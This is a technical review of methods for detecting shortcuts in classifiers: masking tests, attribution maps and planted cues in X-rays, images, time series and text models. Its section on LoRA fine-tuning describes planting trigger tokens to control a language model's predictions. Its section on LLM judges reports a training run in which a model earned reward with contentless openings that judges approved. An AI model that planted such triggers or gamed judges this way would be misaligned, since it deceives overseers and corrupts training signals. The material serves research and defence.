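Removing part of an image usually means painting over it, and the result may look like nothing in the training data. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) studies the resulting errors. In an example from *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026), a model correctly found a tumour in a brain scan, but blacking out irrelevant parts of the scan changed its answer to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. A careless auditor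 might conclude that the model had relied on those parts.

The bias tends to push predictions towards a particular class, so researchers measure it by comparing how often the model predicts each class before and after random masking:

missingness bias = Σ_c q(c) × ln(q(c) / p(c)),

where p(c) is the fraction of clean inputs that the model assigns to class c, and q(c) the fraction of masked inputs. If a model calls half of the clean scans healthy but 90% of the masked ones, the bias is 0.9 × ln(1.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.2) = 0.37. If the proportions stay the same, it is zero.

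Masking can also fail to remove the information. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a model that seems to base its prediction on the pattern of the masked area instead of the remaining pixels. For example, if an auditor covers every hospital marker with a black rectangle, the rectangle still reveals which X-rays had a marker and where it was.

Researchers disagree about what is wrong with such tests. A common objection is that we can't tell whether a model did worse because it lost information or because the input was strange. Hase and colleagues reply that, for a single trained model, the edit clearly caused the change in output. They object instead that this change may not reflect anything the model learned. Suppose we train BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, then test it by replacing the word with a mask token. The training data for this task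 never contained that token, so the model's response to it depends largely on the random starting weights and other chance factors in training. This seems the more serious problem for an audit, because a shortcut is by definition something the model learned from its data.

### Making the edits fairer

The easiest remedy is a control, in which the auditor makes the same kind of edit many times in places that shouldn't matter and counts only the effect beyond what those edits produce. If pasting a hospital tag changes 90% of predictions to "pre-puberty" but a blank patch of the same size changes 85%, there is little evidence that the tag itself matters.

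Another remedy is to use a more realistic replacement. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* recommends blurring or inpainting, which fills the gap with plausible content. However, a generated patch can introduce its own artefacts.

Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words from text. They removed random tokens with each method and measured how much accuracy the model kept. The two best methods were replacing the tokens with a mask token and editing the attention mask so that the model could not attend to them. Setting embeddings to zero was up to 10.45 percentage points worse than using a mask token. Retained accuracy is an imperfect guide, though, because a method that left traces of the removed words would also keep accuracy high.

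Vision transformers process an image as separate patches, and Jain and colleagues show that this lets parts of the image be left out more naturally. But this doesn't help if the auditor paints the patches black instead of leaving them out. The model that missed the visible tumour was a vision transformer, and Sridhar and colleagues had set the masked pixels to zero.

Developers who plan an audit in advance can make edited inputs familiar to the model. Hase and colleagues gave their models a second copy of every training text with 50–95% of its tokens removed and the label unchanged. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average but raised it by up to 22.9 points on texts with missing words. Training on edited inputs doesn't always work so well. When Sridhar and colleagues fine-tuned models on masked inputs, the remaining missingness bias was 0.0007 on brain scans, but 0.17 and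 0.15 on two sets of medical exam questions. If a model is already in use, retraining it also means that the auditor tests a different model.

Sridhar and colleagues instead propose correcting the model's outputs. Their method, MCal, replaces the logits z for a masked input with Wz + b, choosing W and b so that predictions on masked inputs match the model's predictions on the originals as closely as possible. An auditor should fit this correction on random masks rather than on inputs with the suspected cue removed. If removing the cue pushes most predictions into one class, a correction fitted on those inputs would hide that effect by correcting it as bias.

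It is also possible to leave the image alone and edit the model's internal representation. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (2021) trains a linear classifier to detect the cue from the model's penultimate layer. To remove the cue from an image's representation r, it repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of the classifier's weight vector w,

r ← r − s × w,

until the classifier is almost certain that the cue is absent. Adding the vector instead inserts the cue. No pixels change, but the method only guarantees to change the most obvious trace of the cue, and the edited representation may itself be unlike any that a real image produces.

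### Reading the share and the effect together

An auditor can combine an attribution share with a test result. In this table, an effect is "large" if it clearly exceeds the effect of the control edits.

| | Large effect | Small effect |
|---|---|---|
| **High share** | The model depends on the part. If the part also predicts the label in the training data without a proper connection to the task, it is probably a shortcut. | The map may be reacting to a conspicuous shape, or another cue may be compensating. Try inserting the part into other inputs. |
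| **Low share** | The map missed a dependence. Check the baseline, the layer and the treatment of signs. | There is no evidence that the model relies on this part. Other cues remain untested. |

The Fisher vector model with the horse tag belongs in the top left, and the neural network that ignored the tag belongs in the bottom right. Grad-CAM's highlights on a part of the image that the network couldn't use belong in the top right. The black border in the earlier two-input model belongs in the bottom left, because integrated gradients with a black baseline gave the border no attribution even though the output depended on it.

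A suppressor can also produce the top-left result, so the auditor still has to check whether the part predicts the label on its own.

### COVID-19 X-rays

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks the same way as several research groups that had reported accurate COVID-19 detection from chest X-rays. The positive images came from a collection of 408 X-rays taken from journal figures and websites, and the negative images from a collection of 112,120 X-rays at a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the label perfectly.

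The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues tried simpler models, and tried counting a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The gap remained, which made shortcuts the best explanation.

To find the shortcuts, they computed attribution maps with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the left and right markers, arrows, image edges, and shoulders. They also trained generative adversarial networks to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. These networks altered the lungs, but also frequently added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders.

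DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The log-odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image, which divides the odds by about 280, and rose by 13.85 for the negative one, which multiplies the odds by about a million. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. The reported p-values imply that none of these swaps had a greater effect than the marker swap did for the positive image, and only four did for the negative one. They also moved the shoulders of a patient without COVID-19 to the top corners of the image, which raised the log-odds by 6.57.

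This is good evidence that the markers and shoulders mattered in these images. It doesn't show how often they mattered. Measuring that would require a spurious score over many X-rays. The evidence about the borders is weaker because it comes from the maps and from the generative networks, and the networks changed the borders along with everything else.

The failure at new hospitals, rather than attribution, was the first warning sign here. Attribution then helped identify the particular cues, and the swaps confirmed two of them. Testing at another hospital can also miss some shortcuts. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam about equally well in both datasets, so a shortcut based on either could still work at the new hospital and make the external results look better than they should.

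### Overinterpretation

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, used the keep-only test without a particular cue in mind. For each image, they searched for a very small set of pixels that kept the model confident with all the others hidden. They call it overinterpretation when a model treats pixels that mean nothing to people as strong evidence for a class.

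On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes, the networks needed fewer than 5% of the pixels on average to be 99% confident. On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed about 9% of the pixels to be 90% confident. These pixels were mostly along the image borders, although the objects are usually near the centre. In an image of a traffic light, they were in the sky, and in an image of a pizza, they followed the edge of the plate and the table.

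Four people who saw only the selected 5% of pixels in CIFAR-10 images classified 19.2% of the images correctly, when guessing would give 10%. The network ResNet20 classified 92.5% correctly from the selected pixels, the same as on full images. With a random 5% of pixels, it classified only 10% correctly. This control hides just as much of each image, so it shows that the network doesn't simply stay confident whatever the input.

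However, the search may cause part of the result. It tries many combinations and keeps those that the model scores highly, so it can find odd patterns that play little part in ordinary predictions. When Carter and colleagues gave one network's selected pixels to a second network with the same design and training data, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 25.8%. They also found that one cluster of pixels, along the bottom border of CIFAR-10 images, arose only from the way their algorithm broke ties.

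Retraining answers part of this concern. New networks trained only on the selected 5% of each image reached 92.5% accuracy on test images reduced in the same way, so the selected pixels carry information about the class. But those pixels were selected because they supported the original network's answer. The pattern of kept and hidden pixels might therefore reveal that answer to the new network, much as a black rectangle can reveal the position of a marker.

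The evidence comes from the keep-only test. Gradients helped speed up the search on ImageNet, but no attribution map raised the suspicion. The test shows that a few border pixels can be enough for a confident answer, but not that the model ignores the object when the whole image is visible.

### One token in a fine-tuned language model

In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) planted shortcuts in the data for fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a language model to a particular task. They fine-tuned with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones. A setting called the rank determines how many weights are added.

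In the simplest experiment, a single date was inserted at a random place in every training text of one class. A date was then inserted into all 25,000 test texts, whatever their class.

| Model | Predicted class 0 | Predicted class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No planted date | 14,003 | 10,997 |
| Date tied to class 0 | 24,686 | 314 |
| Date tied to class 1 | 512 | 24,488 |

These counts aren't quite spurious scores, because they include texts that the model would have put in the target class anyway. But if the second model would have assigned half of the texts to class 1 without the date, its score would still be at least 97%, because at most 314 of those 12,500 texts stayed in class 1 with the date.

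The date predicted the label perfectly in this training set, which is an extreme case. In other experiments, Mateos Salles and colleagues inserted cues into only half the texts in a class. They compared accuracy on clean test texts with accuracy on texts where the cue agreed with the correct label. When the cues made up 10% of each text's length, the two accuracies differed by 20.1 percentage points for their smallest model at the lowest rank and by 7.0 points at the highest rank. For Llama-3-8B, the difference was less than one point at every rank.

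If a model is already right on 95% of clean texts, a helpful cue can raise its accuracy by at most five percentage points, so the small gap doesn't show that the larger model ignored the cue. Putting the cue on texts of the wrong class, as in the first experiment, is a much stronger test.

The researchers had planted this shortcut, so attribution played no part in finding it. They looked at attention afterwards and found it more concentrated in texts with the cue. They suggest investigating a dataset if the entropy of the attention, a measure of how widely it is spread, is consistently more than 5% lower for one class than for another. But attention is a poor substitute for attribution, as attention sinks show. The researchers also don't report how often this rule would flag a clean dataset.

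A more direct check uses the training data. For each token t, the auditor computes the conditional entropy H(y | t), which measures how uncertain the label y is when the text contains t. With two classes, the entropy is 1 bit if the token is equally common in both and 0 if it appears in only one. The planted date would have an entropy of 0. This check finds tokens that could become shortcuts, and an insertion test can then show whether the model learned them.

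Mateos Salles and colleagues also tried to remove the cues by having other language models paraphrase the texts. This lowered the success rate of manipulation from 50.1% to 18.8%. Leftover markup usually disappeared, but dates and names of countries often survived because they looked like part of the meaning. An auditor who paraphrases a text to remove a cue should therefore check that the cue is gone.

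### Judges that approve empty answers

Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers. The judge receives a question, a reference answer and a response, and decides whether the response is correct. In reinforcement learning, its verdict becomes the reward. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered a weakness in such judges when a training run collapsed. The model being trained had stopped solving problems and was producing only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept marking them correct.

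They then tested judges with ten responses that contained no answer: a blank space, a full stop, a comma, a colon, and six stock openings in several languages. This table shows the percentage of these responses that some of the judges approved, across five sets of questions.

| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
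| Claude 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

This is a version of the keep-only test, since it removes the substance of a response and keeps its surface form. Attribution played no part in the discovery. The failed training run exposed the problem, and testing the judges directly confirmed it.

Some of these cases may not be shortcuts. A judge may tend to approve any response with no content, without having learned to associate a colon with correct answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, LLaMA3-70B approved each of the contentless responses between 63% and 89% of the time, which suggests such a tendency. GPT-4o approved 0.3% of commas, 35.9% of blank spaces and 53.6% of promises to solve the problem step by step, so the particular text clearly mattered.

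Removing the question from the judge's prompt, leaving only the response and the reference answer, cut Qwen2.5-72B's average approval rate on GSM8K from 87.6% to zero. On a set of more open-ended questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. The question evidently contributes to the error in mathematics, but the test doesn't show how.

Zhao and colleagues repaired a smaller judge by training it on empty responses, much as Hase and colleagues trained models on inputs with missing words. They took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled them as wrong. The original model, Qwen2.5-7B, approved 12.6% of empty responses on average. Ordinary training as a judge on 160,000 examples had already reduced this to 1.1%, and adding the truncated solutions reduced it to 0.1%. The judge's agreement with human graders hardly changed, from 0.91 without the truncated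 solutions to 0.90 with them, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

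## How often the sign errs in image models

In most experiments with planted shortcuts, attribution maps highlight a visible cue that the model uses, but many also highlight the cue in models that ignore it. Few studies report true error rates, because most measure how closely a map resembles an ideal one instead of counting the models an auditor would misjudge.

### Tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo and colleagues trained models on three tasks: judging a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and telling ten dog breeds apart. They tied one of three cues (a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background) to a single class. They used their spurious score to pick out "spurious" models, which clearly relied on a cue, and "normal" models, which relied on none.

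They tested the plain gradient, integrated gradients with a black baseline, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image (50 in this case). To compare maps they used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and usually near 0 for unrelated ones. Their measures differ in which maps they compare:

- The known-signal measure compares a spurious model's map of an image with the cue to an ideal map that marks only the cue. High values are good.
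- The cause-for-concern measure compares a spurious model's maps with a normal model's on images without the cue. High values are bad, because an auditor who had only such images would notice nothing odd.
- The false-alarm measure compares the two models' maps on images with the cue. High values are bad, because the normal model then looks like the spurious one.
- A variant of the false-alarm measure compares the normal model's map with the ideal map of the cue. High values suggest that the map marks a cue the model ignores.

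These are the average values for the tag:

| Task | Method | Known signal | Cause for concern | False alarm | False alarm, ideal map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Hand | SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Hand | Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Hand | Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Knee | Gradient | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
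| Knee | SmoothGrad | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Knee | Integrated gradients | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Knee | Guided backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Dogs | Gradient | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Dogs | SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Dogs | Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Dogs | Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

Adebayo and colleagues treat values of 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. By that standard, the maps usually marked the tag when the model relied on it. But the normal models' maps often resembled the ideal tag map almost as closely, and for the gradient on dog photographs they were closer to it (0.76, against 0.71 for the models that relied on the tag). Guided backpropagation had the highest known-signal value in every task and also the highest false-alarm values, as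 we would expect from a method that highlights conspicuous shapes in any model.

Adebayo and colleagues also conclude that maps of images without the tag would not alert an auditor. The similarity between the two models' maps supports this for guided backpropagation (0.64–0.75) but is weak for the other three methods. However, the maps of two normal models that started from different random weights might differ just as much, and an auditor who sees an unusual map of an untagged hand still has no reason to suspect a tag.

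Results for the stripes were similar to those for the tag, but blur was much harder to detect. The known-signal measure fell to between 0.13 and 0.35, and the spurious models' maps of blurred images looked more like the normal models' maps than like the ideal ones. Part of this may be due to the ideal map, which marks the whole blurred background. A model could recognise blur from a few spots, and a faithful map would then match the ideal poorly. The size of the failure is also uncertain because an appendix to the paper gives much higher values for blur on the hand X-rays, from 0.49 to 0.92, under an undefined measure.

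Automatic segmentation, which could suggest cues to an auditor who has none in mind, didn't help much either. Adebayo and colleagues found that it isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tried and didn't work for stripes or blur.

### Why similarity is not an error rate

A known-signal value of 0.65 doesn't mean that a method detects 65% of shortcuts. To measure a detection rate, the researchers would have needed to set a threshold for flagging a model, such as the tag receiving more than 10% of the attribution, and count how many spurious and normal models exceeded it.

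Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that the similarities are hard to interpret. They devised an ideal heatmap method for a toy task and compared it with one that produced pure noise. On the known-signal measure, the ideal method scored 1.000 and the noise 0.965. Both methods scored between 0.990 and 0.996 on the cause-for-concern and false-alarm measures.

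The formula for SSIM suggests a reason. For two maps a and b it is

SSIM = (2μₐμ_b + C₁)(2σₐ_b + C₂) / [(μₐ² + μ_b² + C₁)(σₐ² + σ_b² + C₂)],

where the μ's are average values, σₐ² and σ_b² are variances, σₐ_b is the covariance, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. For two unrelated noise maps with an average of zero and a variance of σ², this becomes C₂ / (2σ² + C₂). With the common setting C₂ = 0.0009, strong noise (σ = 1) gives 0.0004, but faint noise (σ = 0.005) gives 0.95. Faint maps therefore look alike whatever they contain. Adebayo and colleagues did check that random images have a similarity close to zero, but that check doesn't cover maps with much smaller values.

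Cardozo and colleagues proposed a different test. For each cue, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They used maps from 70 models of each kind to train a classifier to tell the two kinds apart, then tested it on maps from the remaining 60 models. The classifier's accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score. A score of 50% means that the maps didn't help the classifier tell the models apart. The noise method scored 51%.

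The idea comes from information theory. If the classifier were perfect, its average loss in bits would be

loss = 1 − D,

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of maps. D is 0 if both kinds of model produce the same maps and 1 if their maps never overlap. Real classifiers fell short of this ideal, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

The experiments tested integrated gradients on dSprites and 3dshapes, two sets of images of simple computer-generated shapes. The last two columns of the table cover images without the cue.

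| Images and cue | All images | Class tied to the cue, cue absent | Other classes, cue absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, corner square | 79.9% | 83.7% | 59.0% |
| dSprites, stripe | 83.1% | 90.1% | 68.9% |
| dSprites, noise | 71.7% | 85.7% | 61.0% |
| 3dshapes, corner square | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 99.6% | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| 3dshapes, noise | 98.7% | 100% | 98.4% |

So the maps contain information about a shortcut even when the image doesn't show the cue. This contradicts a strong reading of Adebayo and colleagues' result, that maps of clean images are useless, but not their practical conclusion. The classifier learned from 70 models that relied on the same cue, whereas an auditor usually has one model and no such examples. It was "unknown" only in that nobody gave the classifier the cue's location. Cardozo and colleagues note that people often can't see the information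 the classifier uses.

The classifier may also have learned something other than reliance on the cue. The invented ideal method, which marked the cue or its usual place whenever the shortcut mattered, scored only 82%, because the two kinds of model gave the same maps on other classes without the cue. Real maps of 3dshapes scored higher, so they must have differed between the two kinds of model in some further way, which any consistent difference between the training procedures could produce.

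Accuracy also combines the two kinds of error. If half the models tested rely on a shortcut and half don't, accuracy equals (d + 1 − f)/2, where d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. An accuracy of 80% could mean 80% detection with 20% false alarms, or 60% detection with no false alarms. An auditor needs to know both rates to decide how far to trust a flag.

### Chest X-rays with planted cues

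Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, compared a wider range of methods on one medical task, detecting an enlarged heart. They added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted obstruction to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive training images. The test images contained the cue in the same proportion, so the models scored higher as that proportion rose, reaching an AUC of almost 1 when every positive image had the cue.

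Their main measure, confounder sensitivity, is

sensitivity = (cue pixels among the 10% of pixels with the highest attribution) / (all cue pixels).

If a tag covers 400 pixels and 300 of them are in the top 10%, the sensitivity is 0.75. A map of random values would score about 0.1. They also measured how much the map changed when they added or removed the cue, since a map that stays the same while the answer changes can't explain the answer.

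SHAP did best among the methods that work on an existing model. It was very good at finding the tag but not at finding the bright lines. Sun and colleagues explain that SHAP scored whole patches of the image in this experiment, and a small tag is more likely than a long line to fit inside a patch. Attri-Net, a classifier that produces a map for each disease and bases its answer on those maps, had the most balanced results. The gradient-based methods did poorly. One of them, guided backpropagation, gave similar scores whether or not the training data had contained the cue.

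This fits its high false-alarm values in Adebayo and colleagues' test, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Sun and colleagues scored only images on which adding the cue changed the prediction, even for models that had never seen the cue in training. Those models did respond to the cue on the scored images, so attribution on the cue may have been correct. The selection also inflates the detection results by leaving out images on which the cue had a smaller effect. Some results for 100% contamination are blank because no image met the condition.

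### Rules that involve several objects

The easiest case is a single tag that determines the answer. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, tested what happens when a model combines several cues. Each image was 64 × 64 pixels and contained some or all of a large box, a small box and a letter A or B, in white on black at random positions. They chose the labels to teach networks seven rules, and confirmed that the networks had learned each one by changing one object at a time.

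Under one simple rule, the answer is 1 if the large box is present and 0 otherwise. Under a more complex rule, the small box decides the answer if the large box is present, and the letter decides it if not. An X-ray model could similarly use the hospital tag only when the lungs are unclear.

Kim and colleagues measured the attribution share on the objects that mattered for each image and counted a share above 50% as a success. With simple rules, most of the ten methods succeeded on average. The exceptions were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and DeConvNet, an older relative of guided backpropagation. Even for the better methods, the share on the relevant object fell as more irrelevant objects appeared in the image, although the rule stayed the same.

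With complex rules, the better methods barely reached 50% on average. Only one version of layer-wise relevance propagation succeeded on every type of image for a complex rule, and it did so for just one rule. Under the conditional rule above, every method failed on images with both boxes. Integrated gradients, one of the better methods, highlighted nearly every object under nearly every rule, so a user could not have told from its maps which rule a network followed.

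The results got worse when the backgrounds were photographs of baseball stadiums. For the hardest type of image, every method then fell far short of 50%, even under a simple rule. But the 50% standard is stricter than an audit needs, because an auditor could still notice a tag with 20% of the attribution. It is more worrying that irrelevant objects sometimes received as much attribution as relevant ones, because no threshold can correct for that.

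How well a method performs also depends on the model it explains. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) applies a causal check to maps for detectors that distinguish photographs from AI-generated pictures. It reports that no method passed on a detector that called 96 of 100 edited pictures real, while most of the same methods passed on a better detector. *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers* (Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns, 2025) also concludes that existing evaluations rest on hidden assumptions and don't compare methods fairly. An error rate from one study is therefore a poor guide to the error rate on another model.

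### Maps compared with radiologists' outlines

Even when no shortcut has been planted, researchers can check how often an accurate model's saliency map highlights the regions where an expert would look. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on X-rays from one American hospital. Both were reasonably accurate on that hospital's X-rays, with average AUCs of 0.847 and 0.837, respectively. The researchers then tested them on X-rays from Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi.

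For 520 findings in the Stanford images, one group of radiologists outlined the abnormality and others marked its most representative point. These points fell inside the outline 88.8% of the time. The peak of the Grad-CAM map fell inside it for 57.5% of findings with the convolutional network and 38.1% with the transformer. Treating every point outside the outline as a warning would therefore flag 42.5% of the convolutional network's maps and 11.2% of the radiologists' points.

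The rates varied greatly by disease. On the convolutional network's home X-rays, the peak was inside the radiologist's box for 96.4% of enlarged hearts. On the X-rays from Hanoi, it was inside the box for 5.3% of cases of thickened lung lining. Shortcuts may explain some of the misses, but so may Grad-CAM's low resolution. The convolutional network's final grid had 10 × 10 cells for an image of 320 × 320 pixels, so a small abnormality could fill only part of one cell.

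Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether a suspicious map predicts a wrong answer, using the enrichment ratio for the chest. Between 47% and 66% of the diseases the models reported were false positives. For the convolutional network, the median ratio was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and incorrect reports.

The table gives the AUC for separating correct reports from incorrect ones, where 0.5 is chance. Confidence here is the distance between the model's score and its threshold for reporting a disease.

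| Hospital | Convolutional network: chest enrichment | Convolutional network: confidence | Transformer: chest enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home hospital | 0.484 | 0.646 | 0.524 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | 0.536 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | 0.522 |

In Hanoi, the convolutional network's correct reports tended to have more attribution in the chest. At the home hospital, among reports with similar confidence, those with more attribution in the chest were wrong slightly more often. A warning system that the researchers tuned at home to combine attribution and confidence therefore did worse in Hanoi than one based on confidence alone. They think much of the reversal came from a different mix of diseases, since within individual diseases, attribution in the chest was close to chance at predicting errors in both places.

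They offer a plausible explanation for why the maps helped so little. A confident false positive needs strong evidence for the disease, and that evidence usually lies in the chest, as it does for a true positive. However, this result concerns wrong answers rather than shortcuts. A model that reads a hospital tag may still be right about a patient, and errors can occur without any shortcut. The study shows that a map focused on the chest is little reassurance about an individual diagnosis, but it doesn't measure how often maps reveal a tag.

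In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) looked for reliance on text in the corner of chest X-rays. They found an attention head that gave the top left corner more than twice as much attention as the centre in 123 of 200 images. When they filled the corner with plausible tissue, attention moved towards the lungs in those images but not in the others.

They then switched the head off in a model that classifies chest X-rays. The model's prediction changed in 4.9% of the images where the head had focused on the corner and in 5.2% of the rest. Switching off three suspicious heads together changed the prediction in 9.8% and 11.7% of these groups, respectively. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other parts of the network carry the same information, which would hide the shortcut from this test. That is possible, but a false alarm would produce the same result.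 They first found the head in a model trained on ordinary pictures, so its attention to corner text can't have begun as a shortcut for diagnosing disease. Painting over the text and checking whether the diagnosis changes would be a better test.

### Studies that count detections

In a small demonstration, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) trains a network to treat a white square in the corner as a sign of "automobile". On images with the square, the attribution map peaked there 96% of the time for the gradient and 100% for Grad-CAM. On images without it, the map still peaked in the empty corner 56% of the time for the gradient and 92% for Grad-CAM.

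The textbook counts the second result in Grad-CAM's favour because the network still relied on that corner. An empty corner can matter, since the absence of the square is evidence against "automobile". With the sheep classifier, however, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep and gave no indication of the missing red patch, so an auditor can't rely on it to highlight the place where a cue usually appears.

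The clearest error rates come from time series, sequences of measurements such as heartbeats or motion-sensor readings. In *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification*, Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues (2025) added a spike to the first time point of every training example in one of two classes but left the test data unchanged. On one dataset of hand movements, this cut test accuracy from 90% to 49%.

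Their detection method averages the gradient of the model's error over all the training examples in a class, separately for each time point t:

δₜ = |(1/n) Σᵢ ∂L/∂xᵢₜ|,

where L is the error and xᵢₜ is the value of example i at time t. Gradients that point in different directions in different examples cancel out, and consistent ones remain. The score for the class is the largest share that any time point has of the total,

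score = maxₜ δₜ / Σₜ δₜ.

If three time points have averages of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the score is 0.6. The method flags a class if its score is above 0.15.

Ibarra and colleagues trained one clean model and one shortcut model on each of 24 datasets. The method flagged the class with the spike in 19 of the 24 shortcut models (79%) and flagged none of the clean models. In four shortcut models, it also flagged the class without the spike, so it was less reliable at showing which class had the problem.

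These rates are probably too favourable. The researchers began with 40 datasets and kept the 24 on which the spike had clearly damaged the model, which left out weaker shortcuts. The threshold of 0.15 is also just above the highest clean-model score, 0.146. The next highest was 0.104, so a threshold between the two would have produced a false alarm. Even without these problems, no false alarms in 24 models is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 12%, and 19 detections in 24 models is consistent with a true detection rate of about 60% to 91%.

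With a false-alarm rate of 12%, only 42% of flags would be right if one model in ten had a shortcut.

Results for audio are similar, but there are fewer cases to count. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025), the experimenters added coughs to speech recordings so that a model would use them to recognise an emotion. The maps located the coughs with an AUC of 0.92. For one recording, the map of a model trained without added coughs also gave the cough some weight. The experimenters think the cough did affect that model slightly, because its training data probably contained very few coughs.

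The next table collects these results. "Not measured" means the study doesn't report that rate, even if it reports some other score. Hasić and colleagues' Counterfactual Modality Attribution flags an unusual balance between image and text. Their rows count single inputs, while those for Ibarra and colleagues count whole models.

| Study | Cue | Method | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
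| Adebayo and colleagues | Hospital tag | Four gradient-based methods | Not measured (similarity to ideal map 0.47–0.88) | Not measured (similarity to ideal map 0.41–0.81) |
| Adebayo and colleagues | Stripes | Four gradient-based methods | Not measured | Not measured |
| Adebayo and colleagues | Background blur | Four gradient-based methods | Not measured (similarity to ideal map 0.13–0.35) | Not measured |
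| Cardozo and colleagues | Square, stripe or noise | Classifier trained on integrated-gradients maps | Not given separately (accuracy 72–100%) | Not given separately |
| Sun and colleagues | Tag, bright lines or obstruction | Five methods and Attri-Net | Not measured | Not measured |
| Kim and colleagues | Boxes and letters | Ten methods | Not measured | Not measured |
| Clark and colleagues | Watermark | Five methods | Not measured | Not measured (about twice the average attribution in clean models) |
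| Chapagai and colleagues | None planted | Chest enrichment | Not measured (AUC 0.48–0.62 for wrong answers) | Not measured |
| Muhumuza and Kalenzi | Corner text, not planted | Attention of single heads | Not measured | Not measured |
| *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* | Cough | Importance over time | Not measured (AUC 0.92 for locating the cough) | Not measured |
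| Ibarra and colleagues | Spike in a time series | Averaged gradients | 79% (19 of 24 models) | 0% (0 of 24 models) |
| Hasić and colleagues | Hospital marker on X-rays | Counterfactual Modality Attribution, 20% threshold | 100% of inputs | 6.7% of inputs |
| Hasić and colleagues | "Site:" line in text | Counterfactual Modality Attribution, 20% threshold | 81.0% of inputs | 4.4% of inputs |

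## How often the sign errs in language models

When researchers plant a meaningless token as a shortcut in a text classifier, some attribution methods rank it first in almost every text, while others do so in less than half. Such tokens suit the check unusually well, because most known shortcuts in language lie in ordinary words or in relations between words, where attribution doesn't fall on meaningless inputs. There seem to be no published error rates for large generative models.

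### Planted tokens in BERT and an LSTM

In the most detailed comparison, *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues planted tokens in three datasets: single sentences from film reviews, full film reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. On each dataset, they trained BERT models and LSTMs, an older design that reads a text one word at a time.

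They used three shortcuts, built from tokens that didn't occur in the original texts:

- **Single token.** The label is 0 if the text contains the token "#0", and 1 if it contains "#1".
- **Token in context.** The same two tokens determine the label, but only if a third planted token is also present.
- **Ordered pair.** The text contains both "#0" and "#1", and whichever comes first determines the label.

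Bastings and colleagues made each dataset 20% larger by copying some of its texts, inserting the shortcut tokens at random positions and setting the labels to match the shortcut. For the two shortcuts that need a pair of tokens, they also inserted one of the tokens into some original texts without changing the label, so that neither token alone determined the label.

To check that the models had learned the shortcuts, they were tested on texts in which only the planted tokens predicted the label. Models trained with a shortcut were right on at least 99.7% of these texts, while models trained on the original data were right on 50%, which is no better than guessing. On ordinary texts, the shortcut lowered accuracy by an average of at most 0.6 percentage points.

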